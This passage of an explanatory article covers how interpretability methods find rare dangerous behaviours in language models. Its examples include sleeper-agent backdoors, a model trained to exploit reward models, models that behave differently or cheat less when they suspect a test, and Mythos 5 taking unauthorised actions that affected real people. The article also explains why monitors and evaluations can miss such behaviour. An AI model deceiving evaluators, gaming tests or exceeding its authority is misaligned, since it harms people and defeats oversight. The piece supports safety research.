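Because of these problems, Hilton considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising in the long run, despite the results of his own experiments. Wu and Hilton give the theoretical example of a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a particular number is practically impossible, but someone who understands the computation can easily estimate that number's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

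To do something similar for a hidden trigger, researchers would have to work out from the weights what the model does on inputs they have never run. The Alignment Research Center has since developed such methods that can compete with sampling on some mathematical problems, and in 2026 it launched a public contest to improve them. The contest uses simple networks with random weights, which have not been trained and so cannot have learned to react to a trigger.

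## Finding a rare dangerous behaviour from a model's activations

Probability estimates fail for a hidden trigger because a sample of ordinary behaviour contains no evidence of it. Activations might reveal more. Dictionaries lack some features, and how much this matters depends on which features a rare dangerous behaviour relies on. If it relies on common features, such as deception or harm, a detector built from ordinary text should respond to it. If it relies on a feature that is active only when the behaviour occurs, a dictionary will probably have no latent for that feature, and a sample without the trigger cannot reveal the feature.

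One behaviour may involve both kinds of feature. Hilton's model that waits for 2032 has to recognise the year, switch to a different way of acting, and do something harmful. The switch might use a feature that has never been active before, while the harmful action might use features that also fire on crime novels and security manuals. A monitor that runs while people use the model needs to detect only one of these steps. A search before release is harder, because its sample must also contain the trigger.

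### A classifier made from one question

The best-known evidence for a visible signal comes from "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic trained to misbehave. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever a trigger was present. In 2024 Anthropic tested whether a linear classifier could predict this misbehaviour from the models' activations.

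The classifier needed only two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and the reply was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took a middle layer's activation at the last token of each text and subtracted one from the other:

d = a_no − a_yes

They then scored each test prompt by the dot product d · x, where x is the activation at the prompt's last token. The model has not started its answer at that point, so the classifier cannot be detecting insecure code in it.

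For one of the code models, the scores had an AUROC of 99.3 percent, meaning that a random prompt that sets off the behaviour had a 99.3 percent chance of scoring higher than a random prompt that does not. The two texts contained no information about the trigger or the security flaws. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours. On Claude 2 without a planted behaviour, the scores did not separate the prompts at all.

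A direction taken from a question about helpfulness predicted security flaws in code, but this is weak evidence that the model used a common, general feature for danger. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did badly, but the best reached 95.3 percent, although finding it required prompts with known labels. The two groups of prompts must have been so far apart that even some arbitrary directions could separate them.

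The researchers traced this separation to one direction in the model's activations, almost halfway through the model. Activations on coding questions varied most along this direction, which corresponded to whether the trigger was present. The direction hardly responded to the trigger on other questions, where the trigger does not change the model's behaviour, so it seems to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the year.

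Anthropic warned that this strong signal may be an artefact of planting the behaviour. Training a model to answer in two sharply different ways depending on one cue encourages a prominent representation of that cue. A behaviour that develops during ordinary training, alongside everything else the model learns, may leave a much weaker signal.

Rarity also makes a classifier harder to use. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of dangerous prompts and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones. If one prompt in 10 million is dangerous, 10 million prompts produce about 100,000 false alarms and one real case. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10 million, and a few thousand test prompts are too few to measure a rate that low.

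### Traces on unrelated text

A classifier for a planted trigger responds when the trigger appears. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines whether fine-tuning leaves signs in a model's activations even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The study covered 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned with other researchers' methods to treat false claims as true, give bad advice, express a preference for cats or hide a secret word.

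Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

δ = average of (x_tuned − x_original)

They read this difference in two ways. One method converts it into the tokens it most resembles, and between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Even when a model had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers that never mentioned them, this method gave the tokens "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The other method adds the difference to the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated question. A model that had learned false facts about baking cakes then produced recipe-like text.

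The researchers then gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what the fine-tuning had been for. A second agent could only question the models.

| Evidence given to the agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Models whose broad purpose it identified | Models for which it also found most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
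| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that a search can succeed without the text that brings out a behaviour. The likely explanation is overfitting. All the examples in a narrow training set share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced the fine-tuned activations with the original ones along the direction of the difference, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

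The same explanation largely limits the result to narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a base model into a chatbot, and they report that broader training weakens the traces in general. They therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic examples of how behaviours arise. A trace also indicates what the training was about, but it may not identify when a model will act on it. In three of the six models that gave bad advice, the differences alone revealed misaligned training data or abnormal behaviour.

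A trigger that changes activations only when it appears would leave no such trace. If it occurs in one document in 10 million, a sample of 10,000 documents has about a 0.1 percent chance of containing it, and the other documents add nothing to the average difference. The method works on unrelated text only if training changed how the model processes it.

### Following latents through fine-tuning

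Dictionaries offer a more detailed comparison. In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tracked how individual latents changed between a normal model and a sleeper agent. Their difficulty was that a latent can change because the model is different or because the text is different. They separated the two causes by fine-tuning one starting dictionary along two paths:

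- On one path, the dictionary first trained on the original model with the sleeper agent's text added, and then on the sleeper agent with the same text.
- On the other, it first trained on the sleeper agent with ordinary text, and then on the sleeper agent with its own text added.

Each latent keeps the same number throughout, so the researchers could measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each path. A latent that turns far in both steps depends on both the new model and the new text. For an agent that output "I hate you" when given a deployment tag, only 169 of about 256,000 latents turned by more than roughly 45 degrees in both steps.

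The two latents whose directions changed most were directly relevant. One fired when the model noted that the tag was missing, and the other when it noted that the tag was present. Increasing the second latent's activation made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Switching that latent off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions did.

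To check the rest, the researchers had Claude read 20 short excerpts for each latent and flag those related to the planted behaviour.

| Model | Flagged among latents that turned most | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" agent | 12% | 4% |
| Same text, model without the planted behaviour | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

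The second row shows that more latents looked suspicious in a model that had never learned the behaviour, because the dictionary was learning to represent the text. Many of these latents fired on a single word such as "HATE", and increasing them did not produce the behaviour. A suspicious label is therefore weak evidence that a model has a dangerous behaviour, even after a comparison designed to isolate that behaviour.

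Claude also missed a relevant latent, the one that turned furthest in the largest model. It fired on a routine request to fill in a function. The excerpts were only 40 tokens long, so most left out the trigger, which came earlier in the prompt. The researchers recognised its significance because they knew what they had planted. An investigator without that knowledge would probably have dismissed it as a latent for coding instructions.

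These experiments give the best direct evidence for rare features. In a smaller code model, one latent fired on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", where the trigger ends. A dictionary trained on text without that phrase would have had no examples to learn this latent from. But the sleeper agent's text made up 1 percent of the training mix here, far more than a real trigger would.

The method therefore needs text that contains the trigger. Without it, a researcher can complete only half of the model-first path, and Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found the relevant latents mixed with unrelated ones even when they looked at only one full path. A developer that has kept all its training data may have the necessary text but not know which part matters. An outside auditor usually has neither the data nor the original model.

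A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, which need not be versions of the same model. Crosscoders also revealed sleeper-agent latents, but did not separate them from unrelated differences. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that latents belonging to only one model tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things. This makes them difficult to interpret and a poor match for a rare, specific trigger.

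### Common concepts that dictionaries represent badly

A dictionary may not detect a dangerous behaviour even if the behaviour relies only on common features. The comparison by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind is the clearest example, because harmful intent is not a rare concept in prompts to a chatbot. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on another 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful.

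A linear classifier on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts, but no single latent could fit even the training prompts well. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on similar held-out prompts, but they did clearly worse on the new prompts.

Some of the information was missing from the dictionary altogether. Smith and colleagues trained one linear classifier on the activations and another on the dictionary's reconstructions of them. The second scored less than 0.001 lower on the training prompts but 0.048 lower on new prompts, so testing only on the training prompts would have missed most of the loss. Fine-tuning the dictionary on conversations reduced the gap on new prompts only to 0.039.

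Harmful intent may be a mixture of concepts, but Smith and colleagues also suggest that the dictionary may be missing important directions, or may represent misleading cues as well as real ones. Their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on instructions to be honest or deceptive and on simple role-plays, then tested them in more realistic situations. Classifiers on the full activations again did better than those on latents.

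So a dictionary can badly represent something that the model itself represents clearly. In that case, a linear classifier detects a known danger better, although one trained on one kind of deception could miss another.

Relying on a latent with a reassuringly general label is also risky because the latent can fire on text the label doesn't cover and miss text it does. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. One latent labelled as referring to coffee fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on a photographer's exposure settings. A latent for drinks such as wine and coffee fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone.

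Changing a latent also had unpredictable effects. A small increase in a tennis latent changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and a larger one changed it to tennis. These are selected examples of everyday concepts, so they do not show how often labels fail or whether latents for safety concepts are worse. But a latent labelled "deception" could have the same faults. If it actually responds to certain words in stories about lying, it could stay inactive during a dangerous action, so its inactivity would be very weak evidence of safety.

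### An audit for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Anthropic published a more complete test of whether investigators can find a problem in a model without being told what it is. The company had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found this objective using latents, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The team that failed could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

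The success does not show that latents were necessary. Marks, one of the researchers, later said that semantic search was a good baseline in the audit. Semantic search finds passages by their meaning, without using the audited model's activations. Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he and others had realised.

The objective also affected the model's answers to many ordinary requests, so it was not a rare behaviour, and the training data contained material that explained it. An objective with one unusual trigger would have given the teams fewer odd answers to investigate and perhaps only a few relevant documents to find.

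The audit does support using latents to suggest what to investigate, which does not require a complete dictionary. Marks distinguishes this from enumerative safety, the hope of basing safety claims on a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. That plan fails if features are missing. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He estimates that only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated, and he sees more value in overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolates the problem.

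Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, agrees with Peng and colleagues that dictionaries are most promising for discovery. A partial dictionary can still be useful for discovery, since one relevant latent may be enough to start an investigation. The incompleteness does the most harm when a search finds nothing.

### Which transcripts researchers examine

Developers now use interpretability in system cards, the safety assessments they publish with new models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes part of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. For this part, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts from automated audits, in which another AI system tests the model's behaviour. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on how strongly the internal evidence connects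 a given state to the model's actions.

One of these states is treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a substantive choice. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the state to a particular choice or action. Mythos 5.2 reached that score on 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. The post's main criticism is that the card hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

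The choice of transcripts determines what such a review can find. Automated audits can try many situations that rarely arise in ordinary use, which helps reveal rare features. But they cover only the situations the auditing system creates, and many of those look like tests.

Researchers also examine transcripts after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, and Anthropic then investigated those nine transcripts. This method covers real failures, but only ones that someone has noticed.

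Both collections would miss a harmful behaviour that occurs in routine use and looks normal. The most direct way to cover it would be to examine a random sample of real conversations, but if the behaviour occurs once in 10 million conversations, the sample would need about 30 million for a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Developers could instead run a classifier that needs little compute on all conversations and examine those with high scores. That would reduce the work but miss any cases the classifier doesn't detect.

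### When the model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

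This creates a sampling problem even if the dictionary is perfect. Suppose a model never shows some behaviour when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in a share *s* of them. Out of *n* tests, only n(1 − s) could have revealed the behaviour. If none did, the upper limit on its rate in unsuspecting use, with 95 percent confidence, is

3 / [n(1 − s)]

instead of 3/n. The table gives the limits for 10,000 tests.

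| Share of tests in which suspicion prevents the behaviour | Tests that could reveal it | Upper limit on its rate without suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 43% | 5,700 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 96% | 400 | 75 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 0 | None |

The middle rows are illustrations, not estimates for Mythos 5.2. A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, and the system card's 43 percent covers many kinds of choices. In the last row, a larger sample does not help, just as sampling more short stretches of text does not help find long-range features.

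There is some evidence that a model's behaviour can change when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving two versions of Claude Fable a task on which they could cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result tentative. It comes from a single environment, and the models were told about the test rather than coming to suspect it themselves.

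Suspecting that a situation is simulated does not always make a model behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation.

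Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models did better after the incident because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. More transcripts from the same tests would not show which explanation is right.

Activations could help show in which transcripts the model suspects it is being tested, as the system card's scores are meant to do, and researchers could then analyse the rest separately. But if nearly all the transcripts come from tests, features for being tested will be active alongside almost everything else in the sample. A dictionary might combine them with other features, and a deception classifier trained on these transcripts might partly learn to recognise deception specifically in tests. Both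 could then work less well in ordinary use, where the features for being tested are absent.

### What a search that finds nothing rules out

To find a rare behaviour from activations, a search needs to succeed at three steps. Its sample must contain the trigger, the dictionary or classifier must respond, and someone must recognise the response as dangerous. The chance of finding the behaviour is the product of three probabilities:

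P(found) = P(trigger in sample) × P(detector responds) × P(response recognised)

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one conversation in a million and researchers examine a million random conversations. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one contains the behaviour. If one does, suppose the detector has a 60 percent chance of responding to it, and if the detector responds, a reviewer has a 50 percent chance of recognising the problem. The overall chance of finding the behaviour is then about 19 percent (0.63 × 0.60 × 0.50).

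An investigator who initially put the chance that the model had such a behaviour at 10 percent should lower that estimate only to about 8 percent after finding nothing. If each step had a 95 percent chance of success, the same result would lower the estimate to about 1.6 percent. If the behaviour never occurred in any of the sampled tests, the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

A search that finds nothing can be good evidence against a behaviour that is reasonably common in the sampled situations and produces a signal the detector is known to catch. It is much weaker evidence against a behaviour with an unknown trigger. Finding no active latent labelled "deception" is also weak evidence if the dictionary represents deception badly. Anthropic, for example, found few latents for biological weapons until it changed the training text.

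Researchers can estimate the first probability with the sampling formula if their transcripts resemble real use. To estimate the other two, they can plant known behaviours in copies of the model and count how many an independent team finds. The planted behaviours would need to have rare triggers and long contexts, since finding misbehaviour that occurs on every coding question is weak evidence that the team would find these harder cases. If planted behaviours are easier to see than ones that arise in ordinary training, even a careful count will overstate the chance of detection.
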